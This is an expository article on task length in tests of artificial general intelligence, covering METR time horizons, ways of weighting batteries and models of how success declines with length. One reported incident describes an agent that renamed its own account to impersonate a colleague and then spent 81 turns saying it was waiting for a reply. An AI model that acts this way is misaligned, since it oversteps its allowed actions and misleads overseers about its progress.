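# Multi-day and open-ended projects in tests of whether AI is general

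## Test batteries for general AI and what makes a task long

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work people do, rather than a single job such as translating or reading X-rays. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could do any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether a system is an AGI.

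Testers can check whether a program translates Finnish well by giving it Finnish texts. Showing that a system is general is harder, because the claim covers many tasks that nobody has tried on it. Testers therefore assemble a task battery, a set of tasks whose combined results they use to decide whether to call the system general. They are inferring from this sample how the system would perform on tasks they haven't tested.

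*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It divides thinking into ten abilities, including working memory and visual processing, gives each a tenth of the total score, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also choose ten faculties, though not the same ten. They ask for private tasks that the system cannot have seen in training, an outside audit, and several formats for each faculty, because the format can raise or lower a score. They would also keep the ten results separate, because a system that falls below the typical person on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work.

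The tasks in these batteries mostly take a person minutes or hours, while much valuable work, such as writing a large application or making a scientific discovery, takes days or months. This claim about valuable work rests on examples, not on a count of working hours. Sample questions from Hendrycks and colleagues include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete and what shape a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, set out to cover longer work, but even its tasks are mostly short. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven that take eight hours each. Calling a system general because it does well on such a battery assumes that success on short tasks carries over to long ones.

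A claim that an AI is general can make that assumption explicit by including a length of time. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to answer trivia and recognise objects, while a one-month AGI would have to outdo people at founding companies. On this view, the question of whether a system is general is incomplete until it specifies a task length, which requires a definition of task length.

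### Agents and human baselines

Tests of general AI now rarely evaluate a language model alone. A model takes in and produces text, so to repair a program or book a trip it also needs tools, such as a browser or a command line, and a control program that runs it in a loop. The control program shows the model its instructions and the current state of its surroundings, carries out the action the model picks, and returns the result. The loop repeats until the model stops or its budget runs out. Here, "agent" means the model, tools and control program together, which can act over many steps without a person.

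Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reserve "agent" for the part that chooses actions and call the surrounding software the harness. The distinction matters because the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness. Burnell and colleagues still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

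A score also needs a human baseline for comparison, which is a timed attempt at a test task by a qualified person with the same instructions and kinds of tools as the agent, and otherwise under the same conditions. Who counts as qualified depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to show where a system falls in the range of human ability. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR researcher David Rein explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that times from people picked at random would not be informative, since they never do this kind of work.

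Most discussions of long tasks rely on human completion time, the time a skilled person takes, which comes from baselines. METR computes it as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five, so a single slow attempt raises the figure less. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25% and says that using failed attempts as evidence would raise them too. The original study had no baseline for 21 of its 169 tasks, so the researchers estimated those times themselves.

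Familiarity with the work affects a task's length far more than the choice of average does. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take ten minutes for someone who has worked on the project for a year.

### Five things called length

Human completion time is only one of the quantities called length. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list five meanings of "long horizon" in research on agents and warn that a test which combines them leaves unclear what it measures. Their list omits human completion time, but it belongs among the five quantities worth distinguishing: human completion time, the agent's running time, the number of steps, dependency depth, and the amount of earlier history the agent must carry.

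Human completion time measures labour rather than difficulty. Daniel Filan illustrated the difference when he interviewed Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that this was partly the point. Plenty of tests already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and METR wanted to factor out expertise, leaving something closer to the number of actions a task requires. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, takes the objection further. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to rank different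 kinds of tasks by hours. Hours can still measure how much work a project contains, and the definitions below use them only for that.

The agent's running time is how long the agent takes by the clock. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to confuse it with the time a person takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write code in one go. Their running time also varies with the company hosting the model. METR's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which METR expects an agent to succeed on half its attempts. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily able to run for eight hours, and may never have had to.

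The number of steps depends on who performs the task, though it seems the most objective of the five measures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, propose counting the fewest effective actions that an ideal performer would need. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, including a search, a price filter, a sort by rating and checkout. By this measure, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one part of a simple job is still doing a short task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, and note that repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. Somebody still has to establish the minimum by expert demonstration or formal analysis, and its size depends on what counts as one action, since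 a single typed command can alter hundreds of files.

A job's dependency depth is the length of its longest chain of stages, where each stage after the first needs the result of the one before. Its volume of work is the total number of stages. Peng and colleagues define both quantities in roughly these terms, and they add that both depend partly on how someone chose to divide the task into stages. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* uses "depth" differently, to count nested goals and branching decisions, so a plain sequence has a depth of one however many stages it has.

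The last quantity is how much of the past an agent needs to take its next step. Chen and colleagues separate three things that people confuse here: the number of steps a task needs, the model's context window (the amount of text it can attend to at once), and whether the system has memory that lasts from one session to the next. These vary independently. A harness can get an agent with a small context window through a very long task by summarising as it goes, though the summaries may omit something important. A system with an enormous window may start every session with no record of the last. The history can also be long when the individual decisions are simple, as in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

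### Cases that pull the measures apart

In everyday work the five tend to rise together, so one word is usually enough for all of them. The table below lists four cases in which they don't. Its entries are rough, and "depth" is the number of stages, using the divisions explained after the table.

| Work | Human labour | Agent's running time | Steps | Dependency depth | History needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
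| 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems | 1,000 hours in total | Short if many copies run at once | Very many | One problem deep | None from one problem to the next |
| 100 independent file renames | Minutes | Seconds | 100, or one with a script | 1 | Almost none |
| A database change carried through to the user's screen | Hours or days | Depends on the agent | Moderate | 4 | What the earlier stages decided |
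| A crop trial | Perhaps a few days | A growing season | Few | About 3 | The plan and the field notes |

METR gives the example of solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task. It treats a search for needles in a ten-million-word haystack the same way. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could each take one piece of either job and work without communicating. METR wants a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split. Its example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

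If a single agent takes all thousand problems in one sitting, its transcript grows, and it starts problem 900 with material from the previous 899 still in its context. Peng and colleagues note that repetitive work with no real dependencies can acquire some in this way, through the shared context window. Bundling can also add real work. When Wang, Bai and colleagues join independent tasks into one, they set the minimum number of actions at the sum of the separate minimums plus an overhead for switching and checking. For example, a robot that has stacked its cubes may need to confirm that it did not knock over a cylinder belonging to another task. METR's answer about the maths problems still holds, because the extra length comes from how the work was arranged, and giving each problem a fresh start removes it.

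Peng and colleagues supply the next contrast, between a hundred independent renames and a change that runs from a database's schema (the plan of its tables) through storage and the interface to the client, the program the user sees. Suppose a shop wants to record a second delivery address for each customer. The schema needs a place for it, the storage code must write it there, the interface must pass it along and the client must display it. That is four stages against a hundred, but each of the four builds on the one before. If the schema allows two addresses and it emerges at the client that some customers have five, all four stages may need doing again. A wrong file name spoils one file. Extra workers help very differently too: a hundred of them could finish the renames in the time one rename takes, while four people on the database change would spend much of their time waiting for each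 other, unless they first agreed on a design. (More stages do give ordinary slips more chances to occur, whatever the depth.)

Depth and history can also vary independently, though this is less obvious. Whoever writes the client needs the finished interface and a description of how to call it, but not the arguments that went into the schema. Someone debugging needs the full record of failed attempts. A deep chain of steps with clean handovers may therefore require far less memory than a much shallower task with a complicated history.

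Some projects take a long time only because they involve waiting. A crop trial might need a day to lay out the plots and, a season later, a day to harvest them and a day to analyse the yields. An order for a replacement part takes five minutes to place and a week to arrive. Whether these count as long tasks depends on whether waiting time is included. METR (2026) describes its measure as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace, and its researchers equate a month with 167 working hours rather than the more than 700 hours in a calendar month. By this measure, the crop trial is three days of work and ordering the part is five minutes.

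Waiting also makes demands on an agent, though different ones from work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, and its only effects outside the agent were a changed account name and a message in the wrong inbox. The run was long when measured in turns, but a person could have done the same things in a minute or two. A person would probably also have checked at some point whether Alex had received the message.

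*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes such cases by the limits a run crosses more than by its size. These limits are the model's context window, the lifetime of a process or session, the interval between human check-ins, and the time before some component fails. A crop trial could outlast a session and span several component failures while the agent does almost nothing, whereas a busy afternoon of programming might exceed only the context window. A battery that includes only one of these kinds of long task doesn't test whether an agent can handle the other.

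### Multi-day projects and open-ended projects

A multi-day project is one coherent piece of work that takes a skilled person more than a working day of about eight hours. Requiring coherence excludes a batch of a thousand separate maths problems, and counting only working time excludes days spent waiting for a parcel. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because nearly every large project can be split to some extent, but somebody has to design the split and make the pieces fit together afterwards. METR's word "trivially" captures this distinction. If dividing the work is a substantial part of it, the work counts as one project.

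The definition does not specify how much help the worker gets. METR (2026) notes that all of its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person, so METR says they cannot show whether an AI that could handle three-year tasks could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or do the job with no manager at all.

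An open-ended project has a goal that is only partly specified, or has no fixed end point. Projects of the first kind can be very small. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the instruction "show churned users", where nobody has said what counts as churned. An agent might take it to mean anyone who has not logged in for 30 days, and the company might mean something else. The agent could find out by asking the right colleague one question. In larger projects, such as a study of why customers leave, working out what to ask may be most of the job.

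A project can take several days without being open-ended. The longest tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's tasks, take a person up to 30 hours, or nearly four working days. Yet each has a clear end point, a target score that the human baseliner tries to reach and that the agent must reach to pass.

RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems that Kwa and colleagues also used, is open-ended but not multi-day. In one problem, part of a neural network has been scrambled, and the task is to restore it as well as possible. The score is continuous, so there is usually something left to improve, and people stop because their eight hours are up. To include such problems in a measure based on success and failure, the researchers had to choose a threshold for success, and they used the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours.

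Founding a company is both a multi-day and an open-ended project. It would not be a task under Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires a checkable criterion of completion.

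## How the mix of task lengths changes a battery's verdict

A battery can give the wrong verdict on generality even when every result in it is correct, because the overall score depends on how many tasks of each length the testers included. A simple argument suggests that most batteries are too generous:

1. The batteries behind claims of generality consist mostly of short tasks.
2. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer.
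3. Long projects make up a large share of valuable work.
4. A score averaged over tasks therefore overstates how general an agent is.

This inflation argument also assumes that a generality score should reflect an agent's ability to do valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that assumption for their own battery, which covers mental abilities, and deny that their score directly predicts how much work AI will automate. The argument has little force against such a narrow claim, but it matters for broader ones, such as the claim that a system with a high score could take over most desk jobs.

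### Task lengths in existing batteries

Early frameworks did not specify task length. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) graded AI systems on performance and generality. It defined generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance (as reproduced in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). It did not list those tasks, so their lengths cannot be checked. According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues wanted tasks with social, economic or artistic value, and two critics, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, later proposed five levels of generality based on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered. An agent could show considerable breadth in this sense on five-minute tasks alone.

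Hendrycks and colleagues give no lengths either, and most of their examples are as quick as the question about the dropped bottle. A few involve longer stretches of time, such as a question about the plot of the film *Wicked* and a request to recall yesterday's conversation, but they require hardly any work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, notes that this kind of definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously. Burnell and colleagues don't ask for tasks of varied length. Each of their tasks isolates one mental faculty, which probably keeps it short. They warn that such tests cannot replace end-to-end trials on the work a system will do.

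Batteries built from people's jobs contain longer tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations. The median task takes an expert four hours, but the mean is 8.6 hours because a few tasks are much longer, up to 605 hours. Three-quarters take eight hours or less, so most tasks still fit within a working day.

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) went further and asked experts to submit past projects that had taken them days or weeks. They turned these into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields of computer-based work, which they describe as ranging from hours to weeks. That range is hard to verify, since a runnable test may be much shorter than the project it came from. In one task the agent chooses between two readers' markings on nine chest X-rays, which does not look like days of work. Agents were allowed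 five hours per task, and only 3.8% of runs hit the limit. *EdgeBench* (2026), a test from ByteDance's research group Seed, puts the average for *Agents' Last Exam* at roughly an hour of agent time.

That average can't substitute for the time a person would need, and it depends heavily on the agent. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in a simple harness averaged about 18 minutes a task, while the coding tool Cursor with its own Composer 2.5 model averaged 2.4 hours. They passed 33% and 34% of the tasks, respectively.

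Tasks in other recent tests have also grown longer. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a software firm, criticized earlier tests for not considering how time-consuming their tasks were. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests the use of ordinary desktop and web software, take people a median of 1.6 hours, up from about two minutes in the first version. Tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), drawn from investment banking, law and consulting, average an estimated 1.8 hours. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the dominant public tests as minute-scale. Its 20 software tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours.

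| Framework or battery | Length of its tasks for a person |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | No list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No lengths; examples mostly take seconds or minutes |
| Burnell and colleagues | No lengths |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Median 1.6 hours |
| *APEX-Agents* | Mean 1.8 hours, by experts' estimates |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Median 4 hours, mean 8.6 hours |
| Sun and colleagues | Source projects took days or weeks |
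| *EdgeBench* | Mean 57 hours, by recorded expert effort |
| Desai and colleagues | 40 to 400 hours, by experts' estimates |

The batteries in frameworks that define AGI consist mostly of short tasks, but this is less true of the newest tests of agents at work. The two tests with the longest tasks have narrower aims than certifying generality. Desai and colleagues cover software and related technical fields, and the ByteDance team wanted to study how agents learn during a run.

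### Success on longer tasks and the share of long work

Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to compare AI work with a professional's work without knowing which was which. The AI models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Results from tests with different task lengths show a similar pattern. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, where top agents finish most tasks within an hour. On the 40-to-400-hour tasks of Desai and colleagues, none of the 13 configurations tested, including Codex with GPT-5.5, passed more than 30% of attempts. These two tests are harder to compare because the longer one also has stricter checks and only 20 tasks. The comparison also covers models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

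Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 38%, 23% and 0% of the tasks in the three difficulty tiers of Agents' Last Exam, from easiest to hardest. Sun and colleagues distinguish the easiest and hardest tiers by how well agents do, so these results don't show how task length affects pass rates. The inflation argument depends only on the decline in pass rates, whatever its cause.

There is little evidence on how much valuable work consists of long projects. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the mix of tasks in agent tests differs from that in the real labour market, but this doesn't show how much of the labour market consists of long projects. No survey seems to divide working time by project length.

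GDPval comes closest, and its published quartiles allow a rough calculation. The shortest quarter of its tasks take at most two hours each, the next quarter at most four, and the third at most eight. Even if every task in those three quarters took the maximum time, together they would contribute only 3.5 hours to the mean of 8.6. The longest quarter, tasks of eight hours or more, must therefore account for at least 59% of the total hours. The single 605-hour task accounts for about 5% of the total.

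These are shares of a collection of tasks, not of anyone's working year. A two-hour job that someone does every day appears once in the collection, and so does a month-long report that someone writes once a year. Weighting tasks by how often people do them could greatly shrink long projects' share. But Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, which may have excluded many long projects. The figures do show that long projects can be a small minority of tasks and still contain most of the work. This is plausibly true of the economy too, but nobody has measured it.

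### A worked example

An invented battery of 100 tasks shows how much this can matter. The success rates are also invented.

| Human time per task | Tasks | Success rate | Tasks solved, on average | Total hours | Hours in solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 hours | 70 | 95% | 66.5 | 17.5 | 16.6 |
| 3 hours | 20 | 75% | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| 20 hours | 8 | 40% | 3.2 | 160 | 64 |
| 100 hours | 2 | 10% | 0.2 | 200 | 20 |
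| All | 100 | | 84.9 | 437.5 | 145.6 |

The agent solves about 85% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 33% of the hours. The figures differ because 70% of the tasks account for 4% of the hours, while the ten longest account for 82%.

The gap has a simple formula. If h is a task's length in hours and s the agent's success rate on it, then

hours-weighted score − task-count score = covariance of h and s ÷ mean of h.

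The covariance is negative when success tends to be lower on longer tasks. Here it is about −2.26, and dividing it by the mean length of 4.375 hours gives −0.516, a gap of nearly 52 percentage points. If all the tasks were equally long, or if the agent did equally well on long and short tasks, the covariance would be zero and the two scores would agree. In the second case, the inflation argument would not apply to the agent.

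Changing the mix also changes the same agent's count-based score. With 25 tasks of each length, the agent would score 55%. If the testers dropped the ten longest tasks to save money, it would score 91%.

### Four ways to report the result

**Counting tasks equally** is the usual method. It doesn't require knowing how long the tasks take people, and no single task affects the score much. If each task succeeds or fails independently, the example score has a standard deviation of about three points from one run to the next, which makes this a good way to compare two agents on the same battery.

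The overall score is much weaker as a verdict on generality, because it depends on whatever mix of task lengths the testers happened to choose. It also rewards the wrong improvements. Raising success on the quarter-hour tasks from 95% to 100% would add 3.5 points to the score, while raising it on the hundred-hour projects from 10% to 60%, surely the more important advance, would add only 1.

If tasks are weighted by hours, the improvement on hundred-hour projects adds 23 points and the improvement on quarter-hour tasks adds 0.2. The resulting score is closer to the share of the battery's labour that an agent could take over. Some researchers already collect the task times this requires. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office software skills, at least two people completed each task without AI help, and the researchers averaged the two shortest valid times. They also estimated a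 market price for each task.

A battery can also weight tasks by their dollar value. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an AI system with a GDPval task's dollar value when the system's output beats or ties with an expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated those values by multiplying hours by the median wage for the occupation, so weighting by dollars is largely weighting by hours with an adjustment for pay.

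The main difficulty is noise, because two projects carry 46% of the weight in the example. With the other tasks at their average, the score is 29% if the agent fails both projects, 52% if it completes one and 74% if it completes both. The score's standard deviation between runs is about 12 points, four times that of the simple count.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also affect an hours-weighted score. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average for the 220 public GDPval tasks at 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis and at 9.5 hours in their summary of the tasks. Weighting also can't make up for long projects that are missing from a battery. Without its ten longest tasks, the example battery gives an hours-weighted score of 80%.

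Weighting tasks by hours can also hide failures on short tasks. An agent that failed every quarter-hour task in the example would lose less than four points, though few people would call it general.

**Requiring a minimum in every length band** prevents an agent from making up for failure at one length with success at another. With a minimum of 50%, the example agent passes the two shorter bands and fails the two longer ones, so it does not qualify as general. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to mental abilities, arguing that an ordinary average lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as requiring human-level performance across the whole profile. This rule seems the closest of the four to the ordinary meaning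 of "general".

However, someone has to choose the bands and the minimum success rate, and bands with few projects give unreliable verdicts. An agent with a true success rate of 10% has a 19% chance of completing at least one of two 100-hour projects, enough to pass a 50% minimum. Even with 25 such projects, the standard error around a true rate of 50% would be ten percentage points. A pass-or-fail verdict also hides progress, since an agent that improves from 10% to 45% still fails. The minimum has to be set against a human baseline, because skilled people don't complete every long project either.

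A battery could publish its success rate for each band of task lengths instead of a single number. The result for the example would be 95%, 75%, 40% and 10%, with the number of tasks in each band. Readers could then weight these rates by the mix of work they care about. A company whose work consists of three-hour jobs would look at the 75%.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend something similar for their ten abilities, although they also publish a total (57% for GPT-5). They point out that a system could score 90% with no ability to store long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Burnell and colleagues also want an estimate of uncertainty around each result, which would be especially useful for the longest band. A single run of two projects can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so testers would need repeated attempts to observe a 10% success rate.

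A list of results by task length does not establish whether the system is general. Two agents may each be better at a different length, and journalists or company marketers may quote only the most flattering band. Even so, the list seems the best starting point, because readers who also know the task lengths can calculate the other three results from it. Anyone who needs a yes or no can then set a minimum result for each band.

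### Predicting long-task performance from short tasks

Short tasks might be enough if scores on them reliably predicted success on long ones. There is some evidence that general scores and measures of task length move together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its model is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that the logarithm of METR's time horizon correlates "pretty well" with this index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that both measures began rising faster at around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. (These models work through a problem at length before answering.)

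The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI cautions that both concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and AI companies have focused their training. A separate index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows only five code submissions, showed no acceleration.

Lewis adds that changes in the tests could produce the shared acceleration. In his analysis, the tests in Epoch's index that date from 2024 or later separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's tasks also come from different collections, and progress on them appears to speed up roughly where the tasks change from very short to longer.

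METR's time horizon is more closely related to the plain share of METR's tasks that a model solves. Lewis finds that the horizon roughly doubles for each additional six percentage points of tasks solved. But both numbers come from the same attempts at the same tasks, so this relationship cannot show that short tasks predict performance on separate long ones.

Even if scores on short tasks correlate strongly with scores on long projects, a battery made up mostly of short tasks can still overstate what an agent can do. Suppose three successive agents score 80%, 90% and 95% on short tasks, and 2%, 5% and 10% on long projects. The correlation is 0.94, and both sets of scores rank the agents in the same order, but the latest agent still fails nine in ten long projects. Testers would need results from long projects to predict that 10% from the agent's 95% on short tasks, and the relationship might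 change with the next generation of agents. Short tasks also lose their predictive value when the best agents all score close to 100%.

*EdgeBench* is a more direct example of successful prediction. It gave five AI models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and recorded how their scores improved. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point on a 100-point scale. This could save testers a lot of computing time, but they would still have to build the long tasks, because the early results came from those same tasks. The forecast works for averages across many tasks, but progress on individual tasks included long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

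### Dividing long projects into short tasks

Another defence of batteries of short tasks is that people usually divide a hundred-hour project into pieces, so an agent that handles the pieces might be all an employer needs. This is true of some projects.

But some of a long project's difficulty is missing from its parts taken separately. Desai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the effort of building software does not grow in proportion to its size, because changes in one component affect others and testing gets harder. They chose tasks that are hard to divide into subtasks, such as rewriting the Kubernetes system for managing servers in another programming language. In *EdgeBench*, agents did better with one continuous run than with independent fresh starts. The fresh starts repeated the whole task, so the comparison does not directly test dividing it, but it suggests that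 agents benefit from carrying forward experience from earlier work. They have no chance to use such experience in a set of separate short tasks.

Dividing a project also requires someone to write a clear brief for each piece. GDPval's tasks come with such briefs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. If a person supplies that context, the test measures the agent and the person together. An agent that was general over long projects would have to work out much of the context itself.

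Someone also has to check the pieces. If an agent completes quarter-hour tasks correctly 95% of the time, a 20-hour project divided into 80 of them will contain four bad pieces on average. *Work Agents* describes a view of agents' practical value that counts the time people spend describing, checking and revising the work as part of the cost. GDPval gives some idea of its size. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who lets an AI try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

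expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − w) × human time,

where w is the AI's win rate against an expert. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, review took 109, and an unaided expert needed 404. With a win rate of 39%, the total was about 360 minutes, so the expert worked only 1.12 times as fast as without help, although GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person. The formula probably understates the benefit, because an expert could often repair a poor draft instead of starting again. But even with a win rate of 100%, two hours of checking would limit the gain to about 3.6 times.

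## Whether long projects fail for more than accumulated small errors

An agent working without a checker has to get every piece of a project right, or repair the pieces it gets wrong. Suppose a project has n stages, the agent completes each with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing can be repaired. The agent then completes the whole project with probability p^n. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs to a program 80% of the time will complete all four in 0.8^4, or 41%, of its attempts, even though no repair is harder than it would be alone.

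Accumulated small errors would by themselves produce a low success rate on long projects. Earlier work may also make later work harder, for instance because the agent has to build on its own mistakes. Success falls with length in both cases, so the decline alone doesn't show whether earlier work is making later work harder.

Small changes in p, the accuracy per step, greatly change how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's overall success rate falls to s after about n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, since a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can mean a tenfold increase in the number of steps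 an agent can complete.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human completion time in place of stages. If an agent gets through each minute's worth of work with probability p, it gets through t minutes with probability p^t. Let h be the length at which this equals one half. Then

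success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h).

The quantity h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The formula also determines the 80% time horizon. Setting 0.5^(t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. (Three stretches of work at 80% each give 0.8^3, or 51%.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, or 0.25h, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

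Later evidence fits the half-life model less well. METR takes both the 50% and 80% horizons from one fitted curve, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a separate method to fit new curves to METR's published runs. On METR's older collection of tasks, these curves put the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at about 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5. On the current collection, the ratio is 0.25 or less for 19 of 20 models. At that ratio, an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of at most an hour, while the half-life model predicts 77 minutes. The model is a fair rule of thumb for tasks near the 50% horizon, but it is too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones.

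In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant failure rate in favour of a curve with one more parameter:

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. In the best fits, k is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant failure rate and 20% of the time with k at 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon would succeed 31% of the time.

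The same curve can arise without agents becoming more reliable as they get further into a task, if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of a test's tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. At 12 hours it still succeeds 30% of the time, almost entirely on the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves that curves like most of METR's are compatible with a failure rate that is constant, falling or rising within each task.

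Tasks of similar length seem to differ widely in how hard they are for AI. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third. Curves of success rate against task length therefore cannot show whether accumulated errors alone explain the failures. To find out, researchers have to compare the same piece of work under different conditions.

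### Comparing the prediction with the whole project

Peng and colleagues propose such a comparison. Testers first run an agent on each stage separately, with correct versions of all the earlier stages already in place, and multiply the success rates to get a prediction for the whole. They then let the same agent attempt the whole project. The horizon residual is

Γ = ln(predicted success ÷ observed success).

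If the agent in the four-repair example completes all four repairs in only 10% of its attempts, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, so it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted.

Testers can also split the residual into a term for each stage. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. The shortfall is largest at the third repair, but something the agent did during the first might have caused it.

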